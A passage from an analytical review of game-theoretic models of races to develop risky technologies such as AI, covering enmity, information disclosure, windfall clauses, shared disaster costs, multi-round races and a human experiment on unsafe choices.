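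Luck also makes weak racers more careful. Without luck, a racer with a capability of 0.07 has almost no chance of winning and chooses a safety level of about 0.04. At m = 4 it wins about 21 percent of the time, so it has something to lose from a disaster and chooses 0.42. Stronger racers can then be more careful too, because a weak rival will no longer give up all its precautions to overtake them.

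With public information, a little luck makes a clear leader less careful and lets a careless laggard win some races. The average risk therefore rises from 49 to 52 percent when m falls from infinity to 10. Under private information, the same change lowers the average risk from 49 to 43 percent.

The reader who commented on the LessWrong post was therefore partly right. Luck removes the most extreme danger of openness, which is that equal racers abandon all precautions. This makes an open race safer than it would be without luck, but it may still be more dangerous than a secret race in which luck matters just as much.

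### Racers with nearly equal capabilities

There are simple formulas for the three conditions when capabilities vary only a little. They help to show why more knowledge can be harmful. Let v be the variance of capability, which is µ²/12 when capabilities are spread evenly from 0 to µ. If m is above 2/η, so that equal racers don't take complete precautions, the winner's expected safety level is approximately

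(2/(ηm)) × (1 + c × m² × v)

The first part is the safety level of equal racers. The second shows how much differences in capability add to it. The value of c depends on what the racers know:

- **No information:** c = 1/2.
- **Private information:** c = (2 + η)/16.
- **Public information:** c = (2 − η)/(4 − η)².

With an enmity of 1, these values are 0.50, 0.19 and 0.11.

The no-information value is the easiest to derive. When the gap Δ is small, p × (1 − p) is about (1/4) × (1 − m²Δ²/4). The average of Δ² is 2v, because the gap is the difference between two independent capabilities. The average reward is therefore m/4 × (1 − m²v/2). Dividing 1/2 by the product of η and this reward gives the formula with c = 1/2.

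The other conditions also depend on how racers adjust their safety levels. With private information, a racer puts half of any small advantage in capability into safety and the other half into performance. This follows from the same balance as before. If safety rises by *a* for each unit of capability, the racer's chance of winning rises by (m/4) × (1 − *a*), while the value of a cut in safety rises by (m/4) × *a*. The two stay equal only if *a* is 1/2.

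With public information, the leader becomes more careful and the laggard less careful. The equation linking Δ and d in the previous section shows that the performance gap is then (2 − η)/(4 − η) of the capability gap. When the enmity η is 1, this fraction is a third.

When one racer is slightly more capable than the other, the gap between their performances is 100 percent of the capability gap with no information, 50 percent with private information and 33 percent with public information. The more the racers know, the more they offset differences in capability by adjusting safety. This makes the race closer, and cutting safety is rewarded most in close races.

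The remaining steps give the values of c for private and public information, taking into account how the reward varies with capability and the fact that more careful racers win more often. The two conditions barely differ when racers have little private information. With m = 5, µ = 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the risk is between 58 and 60 percent whatever the racers know.

The formulas also show that private information is safer than public information at every positive enmity, as long as capabilities vary little enough for the approximation to hold. As enmity approaches zero, both values of c approach 1/8, so the difference disappears.

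### Low enmity reverses the reversal

Without luck, public information is safer than private information mainly when enmity is low. With µ = 1 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, the risk is 42 percent under public information and 56 percent under private information.

Luck can reverse this, making public information more dangerous than private information. With m = 10, the same numerical method gives a risk of 31 percent under private information, while the public-information equations give 35 percent. With no information, both racers take complete precautions.

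So luck does change whether private or public information is safer here, but in the opposite direction to the one Emery-Xu and colleagues describe. Private information is safer when luck plays a larger part, and public information becomes safer when the race is extremely decisive. The switch must happen somewhere above m = 10, because the risks approach their values without luck as m increases.

The risk under private information falls by 25 percentage points because weak racers are less careless, so stronger ones no longer have to take large risks to beat them. With m = 10, a racer with a capability of 0.05 chooses a safety level of 0.40 instead of 0.03, and one with a capability of 0.5 chooses 0.61 instead of 0.33.

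Two numerical examples and an approximation for nearly equal racers don't establish a general rule, because they leave out most combinations of enmity, capability spread and decisiveness. At very low enmity, for example, public information is far safer than private information when luck plays no part, and it may remain safer over a wide range of m. To find out which is safer for a particular technology, a modeller would have to solve the private-information race for the relevant values.

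*Asymmetric information contests* (1998) finds that in ordinary contests, unequal information can make players who value the prize relatively little more likely to win. Ignoring differences in information can therefore give a misleading picture of how efficient a contest is, though the bias isn't systematic and depends on how the players' values are distributed. In the two-type race above, private information instead lowers a weak racer's chance of beating a strong one, from 34 percent with public information to 27 percent.

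The results so far don't support a general policy of revealing capabilities early in a technology's development, when luck matters most, but they don't make a strong case for secrecy either. In the main example, the race is nearly safe at m = 2 whether information is private or public. Making the race less decisive, such as by lowering m from 10 to 4, would reduce the risk by about 20 percentage points in either condition, more than twice the reduction from choosing private over public information.

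### Who would choose to reveal

In the model, racers don't decide what their rivals know. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that real states can reveal their strength to deter a challenger, or spy on each other, and suggest extending the model to include these choices.

The two-type race suggests who would support an agreement to reveal both racers' capabilities. A strong racer expects a payoff of 0.42 under private information but only 0.36 under public information. Disclosure lowers its payoff because, if its rival is also strong, both become less careful. A weak racer's expected payoff rises from 0.17 to 0.19 with disclosure, because it might discover that its rival is weak too.

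Strong racers would therefore oppose the agreement and weak ones would support it, so a racer's willingness to let others inspect its project might be a sign of weakness, and a refusal might be a sign of strength. Rivals could then learn something about capabilities even if nobody agreed to an inspection. If the racers had to decide before learning their own capabilities, both would prefer secrecy, because their average payoff would be 0.29 instead of 0.28.

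Information about danger can also reveal capability. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a laboratory, A, that privately learns how far its research has progressed and whether it has found a hazard. If it has, A can publish a warning that others can verify, or stay silent. Issuing a warning takes resources, for example to pay for independent checks or to remove details that attackers could use. A competing laboratory, B, then decides when to pursue its own research.

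A confirmed hazard gives B a reason to slow down, because it makes rushing riskier. But if A's willingness to warn depends on its own progress, B also learns something from the warning about how close the race is, and that could encourage B to speed up. The race model leaves out this link because its racers already know how dangerous each safety level is.

Openness may also help if racers can observe and respond to each other's actions. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high enough risk of disaster relative to their profits want to stop only if their rivals stop too. When they can't reliably observe whether a rival has stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each firm prefers to wait for the others to stop first. An inspector who could confirm that a rival had stopped would help these firms, as openness about capabilities does in the model by Fudenberg and Koh.

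## Changing the stakes: enmity, shared danger and disasters worse than defeat

A racer cuts safety only because it values its own safe win more than a safe win by its rival. Enmity, η, measures this difference, so lowering it makes racers more careful. The size of the effect depends on decisiveness, m. Two equally capable racers who know each other's capabilities choose a safety level of 2/(ηm), so halving enmity has the same effect as halving decisiveness.

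Reducing enmity helps much less when enmity is high. With m = 10, reducing it from 1 to 0.8 lowers the risk only from 80 to 75 percent, while reducing it from 0.4 to 0.2 lowers the risk from 50 percent to zero. Emery-Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated races with public information and µ = 0.72. In decisive races, the risk rises steeply while enmity is low and then levels off. Partly reconciling bitter rivals may therefore reduce the risk very little, while a small quarrel between friendly states may raise it a lot.

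Enmity can be high because two states are already rivals, or because the technology would give the winner a lot of power. Emery-Xu and colleagues presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks if Britain, not Germany, had been building an atomic bomb. They also expect even bitter rivals to cut few corners in a race for a slightly better tank. But they note Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the race, which enmity towards Germany can't explain.

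Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. The initial level of enmity would be hard to infer from the racers' behaviour, because equal racers with high enmity and low decisiveness act just like equal racers with low enmity and high decisiveness. Gan has the same difficulty with AI labs. Gan can infer only the product of two numbers from how fast the labs race: the size of the prize and how much an early finish improves a lab's chance of winning it.

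### Promising to share the winnings

In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, in which AI companies promise to give much of any extremely large profits to good causes. Bova and colleagues added this promise to the race without luck. The winner gives away a share τ of its prize, and ω measures how much less the companies value a donation than their own profits. If ω is 0, they value the two equally, and if ω is 1, they consider a donation no better than a disaster.

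A safe win is then worth 1 − τω to the winner, and the loser gets (1 − τ)η less than that. Dividing both payoffs by 1 − τω turns this back into the original race, but with an enmity of

η × (1 − τ)/(1 − τω)

Suppose A and B, with capabilities of 1.5 and 0.9 and an enmity of 0.8, both promise to donate 36 percent of the prize, and ω is 0.4. Their effective enmity falls to 0.6, which equals the gap between their capabilities, so A's safety level rises from 0.75 to 1. A's payoff rises from 0.75 to 0.86 even after the donation, and B's rises from 0.15 to 0.34. A larger promise would only lower A's payoff, because A already takes complete precautions. If ω were 1, no promise would change the effective enmity.

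In Bova and colleagues' model, the clause takes effect only if every company signs. They conclude that companies that sign before knowing their capabilities would have no reason to leave after learning them. Their payoff formulas contradict this. In their main example, µ is 2 and η is 0.5, and a company that knows nobody's capability expects a payoff of 0.58 without a clause. With ω = 0.4, promising the whole prize guarantees complete precautions and raises the payoff to 0.60, so everyone signs. But in 72 percent of races, one company then finds that it is more than 0.3 ahead and would get more than 0.60 without the clause.

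The mistake seems to come from how Bova and colleagues treat leaders that would be fully safe anyway. In their averages, they count such a leader as willing to sign whenever ω is at most 0.5, although it gains no safety from the clause and loses part of its prize. An early clause would therefore have to be legally binding, and O'Keefe and colleagues worried that a company with a large enough windfall could disrupt the legal proceedings.

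### When losers are dangerous too

In the basic model only the winner can cause a disaster. But a race often involves a series of tests, and the eventual loser runs some of them. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore give the winner's safety level a weight of γ in overall safety and the loser's a weight of 1 − γ, with γ between 0.5 and 1. The basic model is the case where γ is 1.

With the safety levels from the first example, 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B, lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 raises the risk from 26 to 30 percent, and the risk no longer depends on who wins. This is a mild version of shared danger, because it divides a fixed amount of risk between the projects instead of letting each cause its own disaster.

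The effect on incentives is easiest to derive when racers have no information. Both choose the same safety level, s, and each wins half the time. Consider a small cut in safety, ε:

- If the racer wins, the cut lowers overall safety by γε, and the racer bears all of that loss.
- If it loses, the cut lowers overall safety by (1 − γ)ε. The rival's safe win is worth only 1 − η to the racer, so it loses (1 − γ)(1 − η)ε.

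The expected cost is therefore ε/2 × [γ + (1 − γ)(1 − η)], compared with ε/2 in the basic model. The benefit hasn't changed, because both racers have the same safety level and winning is still worth ηs more than losing. The equilibrium safety level is therefore the earlier one multiplied by

γ + (1 − γ)(1 − η)

with the usual maximum of 1. If η and µ are both 1 and there is no noise, the earlier level is 0.5. Moving γ from 1 to 0.5 halves it to 0.25, so the risk rises from 50 to 75 percent.

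The whole increase comes from each racer bearing less of the harm from its own carelessness. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this to air pollution. According to Todd Sandler, states have cut their sulphur emissions much more than their nitrogen oxide emissions since 1985. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to each state bearing far more of the harm from its own sulphur than from its own nitrogen oxides.

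When racers know each other's capabilities, the risk also rises because a careless laggard adds to the danger even when it loses. In the earlier race with an enmity of 1, m = 5 and a capability gap of 0.67, the leader's safety level was 0.74, the laggard's was 0.27 and the risk was 38 percent. Giving the two levels equal weight raises the risk to 49 percent before either racer adjusts. The laggard then drops all its precautions, because the leader's precautions would still provide half of the safety if the laggard won. The leader cuts its own level to 0.56, and the risk reaches 72 percent.

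Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that a bigger role for the loser makes the race more dangerous, whatever the racers know. Their simulations, which use an enmity of 0.9, support this for public information. Their formula for private information contains the same error as their basic formula. The error disappears when there is no luck, but even then the conclusion does not hold at lower enmity.

In a race without luck in which each racer knows only its own capability, suppose µ is 1 and η is 1/3. If only the winner's safety counts, weak racers have almost nothing to lose and the risk is 50 percent. If γ is 0.5, a racer that is certain to lose still values its rival's safe win at 2/3 and provides half of the safety, so each unit of safety it gives up lowers its expected payoff by 1/3. When everyone else takes complete precautions, giving up that unit can raise its chance of winning by at most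 1. Winning is worth only 1/3 more than losing, so the gain is at most 1/3. Even the weakest racer therefore gains nothing by cutting safety, and stronger racers would be worse off. Everybody takes complete precautions, and the risk falls to zero.

In Gan's model of three AI labs, any lab can cause the catastrophe, and each takes account of only a third of the danger it adds. Gan calculates what happens when labs no longer compete for the prize, when each lab counts all of the danger from its own research, and when a common rule sets the pace:

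| | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Labs race for the prize and count a third of the danger | 75% |
| Labs race for the prize but count all of it | 33% |
| Speed doesn't affect who gets the prize | 12% |
| A common rule sets the pace for everyone | 6% |

The two incentives reinforce each other, because counting only a third of the danger makes every reason to hurry, including the prize, three times as strong relative to the danger. The figures are illustrative, since Gan took the 75 percent from a published scenario and set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research.

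In the same model, labs that published every capability finding immediately would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead and each would take all of the danger into account. Gan acknowledges that real labs publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### If disaster is worse than defeat

With an enmity of 1, a state in the basic model considers a rival's victory no better than a disaster. In reality, a state might well prefer defeat to a catastrophe that destroys both sides. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow states to differ in how bad they consider a disaster, and suggest that democracies consider it worse than autocracies do because they take more care to limit casualties in war. They find that races become safer as the average cost of disaster rises. They also find that a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing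 an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because it responds to its rival's carelessness. The link to regime type is speculative, though, since a democracy went ahead with the first atomic test despite Teller's fears.

If a disaster is worth −C to both racers instead of 0, the existing model still applies, with enmity η/(1 + C) in place of η. Adding C to every payoff and then dividing by 1 + C changes nobody's choices. These steps make a safe win worth 1 again, a disaster 0, and a rival's safe win 1 − η/(1 + C). For example, if η and C are both 1, the gap between disaster and defeat equals the gap between defeat and victory, and the racers behave as if enmity were 0.5.

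Roussel and colleagues include such a cost in their pause-or-race model, in which a race between the two states ends in disaster 15 percent of the time. They chose this figure after looking at surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more.

Suppose that enmity is 1, σ (which is 1/m) is 0.1 and the leader is 0.1 ahead. If both states make the same choice, the laggard wins 27 percent of the time. If it races while the leader pauses, it gains 0.15 in performance, which turns its deficit of 0.1 into a lead of 0.05, and it wins 62 percent of the time. Its expected payoff is 0.27 if it pauses too and 0.62 × (0.85 − 0.15C) if it races, so racing is better for it unless C is at least 2.8.

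The leader would be content to pause if the laggard did. If the laggard races, pausing cuts the leader's chance of winning from 73 to 38 percent, and it pauses anyway only if C is at least 4.3. There are then three possible outcomes at this gap, and a fourth when the leader is further ahead:

- **Preemption:** If C is below 2.8, both states race. Roussel and colleagues describe this as a race that both may know will probably end in ruin, although in their own model it ends safely 85 percent of the time.
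- **Trust:** If C is between 2.8 and 4.3, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race. Firms in *Racing to Ruin* face the same problem when the risk is high.
- **Safe Harmony:** If C is above 4.3, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, so the laggard pauses too.
- **Subversion:** If the leader is 0.3 ahead, it can afford to pause even against a racing laggard. The laggard races to catch up unless C is at least 3.9.

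The next table shows how the ranges of C change when uncertainty doubles.

| Gap | σ | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | below 1.2 | 1.2 to 1.4 | never | above 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | never | never | below 3.9 | above 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | below 0.15 | never | 0.15 to 1.9 | above 1.9 |

When the gap is 0.1, more uncertainty makes both states more willing to pause and almost eliminates the Trust range. When the gap is 0.3, more uncertainty makes the laggard more willing to pause and the leader less willing, as before, which creates the small Preemption range in the last row.

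### Can a shared disaster deter anyone?

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that no disaster is bad enough to stop a race if both sides would suffer it equally. In Tan's model, a state decides whether to deploy a powerful AI system now or let its rival do so. The risk of disaster is the same whoever deploys. The harm from a disaster therefore lowers both payoffs equally, and the choice depends only on the advantage of being first. A bigger disaster only widens what Tan calls the suicide region, in which states deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

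The two models differ in what a cautious state can achieve. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses can win by luck, and its win is then safe. In the example with a gap of 0.1 and σ = 0.1, a laggard that pauses against a racing leader still wins 8 percent of the time, so it pauses if C is at least 13.4. As luck disappears, that chance goes to zero and no value of C is high enough to make the laggard pause, which is Tan's result.

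Tan also assumes that the rival is about to deploy. If each state expected the other to wait, neither would gain by deploying at a loss, so a race in the suicide region can also end peacefully. As in the Trust range, the outcome depends on what the states expect of each other.

Tan proposes two remedies. One is a liability that only the deploying state pays, so that it doesn't cancel out. For that state to wait as long as is best for both, the liability would have to be twice the loss each would suffer in a disaster. Tan concedes that nobody could put up enough money to cover global ruin, but argues that a smaller sum would still delay deployment. The other remedy is to share the prize, as in a windfall clause. The share the second state needs grows with the loss from a disaster and approaches one half.

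### How much depends on having only two choices

Roussel and colleagues defend limiting states to pausing or racing as closer to how governments decide, though they suggest adding a third option of developing more carefully. Without this limit, the Trust outcome disappears. If states can choose any safety level, Emery-Xu and colleagues report exactly one equilibrium under public information for every positive m. Their result still applies when states share the harm from a disaster, because that only lowers the effective enmity.

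The table compares the disaster risk in the two versions, again with an enmity of 1, σ = 0.1 and a gap of 0.1.

| Cost of disaster (C) | Pause or race | Any safety level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 79% |
| 2 | 15% | 36% |
| 3 | 0% or 15% | 15% |
| 4 | 0% or 15% | 2% |
| 5 | 0% | 1% |
| 7 | 0% | 0% |

When C is low, the two-choice model makes the race look far safer than it would otherwise be, because it caps the risk the states can take at 15 percent. When C is high, the model slightly overstates how easy a complete pause is to achieve. A laggard that can make a tiny cut in safety takes complete precautions only if C is at least 6.3. In both versions, the race is safer the worse a disaster would be.

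The size of the permitted safety cut also matters. If racing carried a 30 percent risk instead of 15 percent, the Trust range would run from 1.3 to 11 instead of from 2.8 to 4.3. A pause by both would be easier to keep up, but a leader facing a racing laggard would find it much harder to pause alone. This is because giving up twice as much safety also doubles the speed a state gains by racing.

This complicates the argument by Roussel and colleagues that a moratorium is becoming more realistic. They point to rising concern about AI, including a 2023 letter with more than 30,000 signatures calling for a six-month pause, and to the government safety institutes that followed. Much of this evidence could mean that people think a disaster is more likely, rather than that it would be worse, and those two changes have different effects in the model.

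Fudenberg and Koh let two firms choose any speed from a standstill to a full race, and their model still gives some support for treating the choice as all-or-nothing. When the firms are level, both pause if their technology is not too far ahead of what safety research can handle, and both race if it is too far ahead. A greater hazard makes them more likely to hold back.

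## Races that unfold over several rounds: theory and experiments

In a race that lasts for years, the racers learn who is ahead and can adjust their strategies in response. A contest success function applied only once leaves this out. In economists' models, a racer that falls behind might give up, which would take pressure off the leader, or it might take bigger risks to catch up.

### Laggards that give up

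Suppose two labs compete over up to three rounds, and the first to win two gets a prize worth 1. In each round, both labs choose how much effort to put in, and a lab's chance of winning the round is its share of the total effort (the ratio function with m = 1). Neither lab can recover its effort, whether it wins or loses.

If each lab has won a round, the third round decides the race. Each makes an effort of 0.25 and wins half the time, so each expects a payoff of 0.25. In the second round, the lab that won the first gets 1 if it wins again and expects 0.25 if it loses, so it has 0.75 at stake. The laggard has only 0.25 at stake, the payoff it expects from drawing level.

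The leader therefore makes three times as much effort as the laggard, 0.14 against 0.05, and wins the second round 75 percent of the time. The winner of the first round takes the prize in 87.5 percent of races, compared with 75 percent if both labs always made the same effort.

In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) found that in longer races of this kind, the leader makes more effort than the laggard and both try harder as the gap between them narrows. In the three-round example, the labs' combined effort is 0.33 in the first round, falls to 0.19 once one of them leads, and rises to 0.50 if the laggard draws level.

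Luck keeps the laggard in the race. In the second round, it makes 60 percent as much effort as the leader when m = 0.5 and a third as much when m = 1. Without luck, it makes no effort, because it would gain nothing by drawing level. Two level labs would together spend as much on the third round, on average, as the prize is worth. The lab that wins the first round therefore wins the race, with almost no effort in the second round. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* similarly concluded in 1983 that even a tiny head start can make a rival drop out if the rival can see it and has no way to leap ahead.

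Giving up makes sense only if competitors must pay for their effort even when they lose, as they do for chips and salaries. In the one-shot safety race, a loser suffers no harm from having been careless, so a laggard takes fewer precautions instead of dropping out.

### Laggards that gamble

A laggard may also be able to choose how much luck affects the outcome. Suppose it is 1 behind in performance and m is 5, so it wins less than 1 percent of the time. If it switches to a research approach with much less predictable results, lowering m to 1, it wins 27 percent of the time. Even if the new approach also lowers its expected performance by 0.5, it wins 18 percent of the time, so the switch is still worthwhile. The leader prefers predictable results, because the same drop in m would cut its chance of winning from 99 to 73 percent, even with no loss of performance.

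In *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance*, Cabral (2003) gives conditions under which the leader chooses the safe technology and the laggard chooses the risky one. Decisiveness then depends partly on the state of the race. A technology that would make a race between equals highly decisive may make it much less so when one competitor is far behind and can try a long shot.

The leader's choice also depends on whether the two gambles would succeed or fail together, which Nieken and Sliwka (2010) studied in *Risk-taking tournaments*. If both labs bet on the same untested idea, the leader stays ahead whether or not the idea works. The leader may therefore copy the laggard's gamble to protect its lead.

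"Risky" in these models means unpredictable, not dangerous. A lab can bet on an unusual design and still test it thoroughly. In the safety race, dropping precautions raises performance by a known amount and leaves m unchanged. The theory that laggards gamble therefore predicts that they will be careless only where carelessness also makes their results less predictable, for example because a lab skips the small trials that would have shown whether its design works.

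### Hiding the score

Hiding progress makes a laggard that would otherwise be discouraged try harder. Suppose nobody announces who won the first round in the three-round example. Each lab then has an even chance of being ahead, so on average it has 0.5 at stake in the second round and makes an effort of 0.125. The laggard's effort is more than twice what it would be if it knew it was behind. The labs' combined effort over the whole race rises from 0.64 to 0.75 on average, and the race goes to a third round half the time instead of a quarter of the time.

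By contrast, a laggard that would gamble if it knew it was behind becomes more cautious when it doesn't know. A lab that can't tell whether it is 1 ahead or 1 behind wins half the time with the predictable approach. The long shot, which lowers performance by 0.5, would win 18 percent of the time from behind and 62 percent from in front. That averages 40 percent, so the lab has no reason to try it.

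News of a rival's progress can also show that the goal is achievable. In *Designing Dynamic Contests* (2019), Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir study contestants who don't know whether an innovation is possible and learn about it from their own work and each other's progress. Publishing progress can encourage contestants who were losing hope, but it can also discourage those who learn that they are far behind. An organiser therefore has to choose both whether and when to reveal progress.

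Hiding progress on a dangerous technology is likely to speed up the race if laggards tend to give up, and to calm it if they tend to gamble. These effects add to the one-shot effect of secrecy, which keeps equal racers from learning how close they are.

### Races with a shared danger

Three models from 2026 add a danger that depends on the pace of the race and would end the race for everyone. They differ in what a racer gains from being ahead and in what the racers can see.

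| Model | What a lead brings | What racers see during the race |
|---|---|---|
| *Racing to Ruin* | In the main example, a larger share of the market, given by the logistic function | Whether the rival has stopped, at once or after a delay |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Higher profits for as long as it lasts, with no final winner | The rival's capability, at once or after a delay |
| Gan | Better odds of a single prize, given by a logistic function of arrival dates | Nothing they can respond to, because each lab sets its pace once |

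In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms advance at the same speed until they choose to stop for good. Only the more advanced technology creates danger, and only while it is still advancing. A firm that continues therefore compares the growth in its profits with the hazard, the chance of disaster per unit of time.

In one example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.3. When the firms are level, moving ahead of a rival that has stopped adds another m/2 to that rate, because the firm also takes market share. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the hazard reaches 0.3 + m/2. A firm can safely stop first at that point, because its rival will see it stop and have nothing to gain by continuing.

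By that point, the total risk of disaster is 22 percent if m is 0 and 78 percent if m is 1. A decisive race is therefore still unsafe, even though the racers avoid an endless race by seeing each other stop.

When m is above about 1.8, the firms stop at different times in the equilibrium that the paper computes, and the second firm stops short of the limit. The paper also gives a minimum distance that the race must cover, and the risk at that distance falls from 44 percent at m = 1 to 36 percent at m = 2. *Racing to Ruin* attributes the fall to the trailing firm becoming discouraged, but the formula describes the leading firm, which has little left to gain by advancing once it has nearly the whole market.

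The firms can fail to stop if each is slow to learn what the other has done. In a second example, the hazard is constant at 1, so a disaster takes one unit of time to occur on average. An endless race becomes an equilibrium only if a firm takes more than 15 units of time, on average, to learn that its rival has stopped. A disaster would almost certainly have happened by then, so slow learning alone does little to explain why firms would keep racing in this example.

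It matters much more if each firm suspects that its rival would never stop. Suppose each sees only an 8 percent chance that the other is willing to stop at all. The effect of faster news then changes direction:

- If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time, two willing firms can both stop on an agreed date. Waiting to check that the other has stopped would take too long.
- If news takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, checking is cheap enough that each firm prefers to wait. Neither stops, and the race ends in disaster.
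- If news is faster still, a firm gains by stopping first, because a willing rival will soon see it and stop as well.

A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore destroy an agreement that a large improvement would support.

Fudenberg and Koh let firms pause and resume in their second model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and danger arises only when the leading firm's capability is ahead of it. The firms can race, or they can avoid all risk by keeping pace with safety research.

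Suppose that safety research advances at half the speed of a racing firm, that a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, and that its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety research, each firm's profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. If the hazard from getting ahead of safety research is a constant below 0.5, the extra growth is worth the danger, and the firms can't sustain a safe pace. If a firm's rival will race anyway, the firm gains 0.5 × 2 = 1 by racing too. When the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, the firms may therefore either race or keep pace, depending on what each expects of the other. When the hazard is above 1, racing whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium.

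Development has no direct cost in this model, so in the safer equilibrium the laggard always works at full speed instead of giving up or gambling. If the leader's advantage is small and safety research has kept up, the leader waits for its rival to catch up, and then both keep pace. The laggard's haste is harmless because only the leader's capability creates danger. In the one-shot race, by contrast, a careless laggard may win and cause the disaster.

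Restraint also depends on how soon each firm sees its rival's progress. With a discount rate of 3, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum delay at which the firms can still keep pace of 0.20 units of time when the hazard is 0.7 and 0.61 when it is 0.9. A racing firm can multiply its own profits by seven in one unit of time. Once the hazard reaches 1, the firms can keep pace however long the delay. In this model, more dangerous technologies therefore need less monitoring, provided that both firms know how dangerous they are.

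In Gan's model of three labs, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Halving the decisiveness of this contest lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent, and doubling it raises the risk to 81 percent. The increase would probably be larger if the labs had not reached the model's cap on the share of computing power they can put into research. Less decisiveness lowers the risk because the labs are identical, as it does in one-shot races between equals.

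Restraint by one lab reduces the risk much less than restraint by all three. If one lab commits to the slow pace that would be best for all three jointly, and the other two know this in advance, they reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, compared with 6 percent if all three slow down. Gan acknowledges that these results might change if the labs could observe who was ahead.

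Tan predicts that a smaller disaster along the way won't slow a race, contrary to what many people expect, because the advantage of being first remains. This follows if the racers already knew how dangerous the technology was. But if they learned from the accident that the hazard was higher than they had thought, Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that they could switch from racing to restraint.

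### How people play

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race with several rounds. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either a safe move, which took them one step forward, or an unsafe move, which took them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Both players could see the score and each other's previous moves.

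The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. An unsafe move also earned 1.4 units more than a safe one in that round. But unsafe moves could cause the winner to suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk, and the winner's setback did not harm the loser.

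Luck played no part in who won, so a tiny lead greatly raised a player's expected payoff. If both players made only safe moves for nine rounds, each would get 59 units. If one player instead made a single unsafe move, that player would win outright and expect about 99 units, even in the group with the 90 percent maximum.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a person's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe moves. The data supported neither prediction. After the first round, players in both groups chose the unsafe move 56 percent of the time.

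The researchers later recruited the group with the 10 percent maximum, whose players made unsafe moves 64 percent of the time. (One caption in the paper gets the direction of the difference between the groups wrong.) But this group also differed in other ways. For example, 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The difference in unsafe moves is no longer statistically significant in the regressions, which control for nationality, age and sex.

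The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. In one version of the analysis, being a step further ahead makes an unsafe move less likely (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). A player who would otherwise choose the unsafe move half the time would choose it 43 percent of the time. In another version, which leaves out the player's first move, the coefficient is −0.238 and not significant (p = 0.113).

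Both coefficients apply only when both players' previous moves were safe. If the player's own last move was unsafe and the rival's was safe, the first version gives a coefficient of +0.17, so players who are ahead are slightly more likely to make another unsafe move. Simpler versions that assume position affects everyone the same way also give small positive coefficients, but neither is significant at the 5 percent level.

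These results don't rule out that the same player takes more risks when behind. Unsafe moves put players ahead, so the leaders include many people who were inclined to play unsafely from the start, which could hide the effect of falling behind. An experimenter could separate the effect of position from players' initial inclinations by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

The weak result is more surprising given the players' incentives. A player who is certain to lose should always choose the unsafe move, because it earns more in every round and only winners face the setback. With a maximum risk of 60 or 90 percent, a leader whose lead is secure should choose the safe move. In a nine-round race, each further unsafe move would earn the leader 1.4 units but lose it about 7 or 11 units on average, respectively, by raising the risk of a setback. Laggards have the same incentive in the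 one-shot race, and people seem to follow it only loosely.

Players responded more clearly to their rival's last move. A player who would choose the unsafe move half the time when the score was level and both players had just played safe would choose it about 65 percent of the time if the rival had just played unsafe instead. But the coefficient for the rival's last move is less than half as large, and not quite significant (p = 0.057), in the analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance, which allows some pairs to be more careless than others in general. It is hard to tell which analysis is closer to the truth, because players who copy each other also create careful pairs and careless pairs.

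Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players copy strategies that earn more. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reconstructed it in *Humans Are More Diverse* and found that, at its main settings, it predicts unsafe moves 99, 98 and 2 percent of the time for the three levels of risk. The people in the experiment were far less sensitive to risk. To match their behaviour more closely, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make the simulated players respond much more weakly to differences in earnings.

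The experiment tests only part of the theory of laggards. Neither move takes effort, so players save nothing by giving up. An unsafe move always takes a player exactly half a step further than a safe one, so a laggard can't gamble on a sudden breakthrough.

Older experiments on contests are closer to the second case. According to Fernández Domingos and Han's review, participants often take more risks when their chance of winning is low or when the winner takes a larger share of the prize, though the results vary with the rules and with how earlier contests went. The review mentions a repeated patent race that Zizzo ran in 2002, but little other work on races in which risky moves both speed up progress and build up danger.

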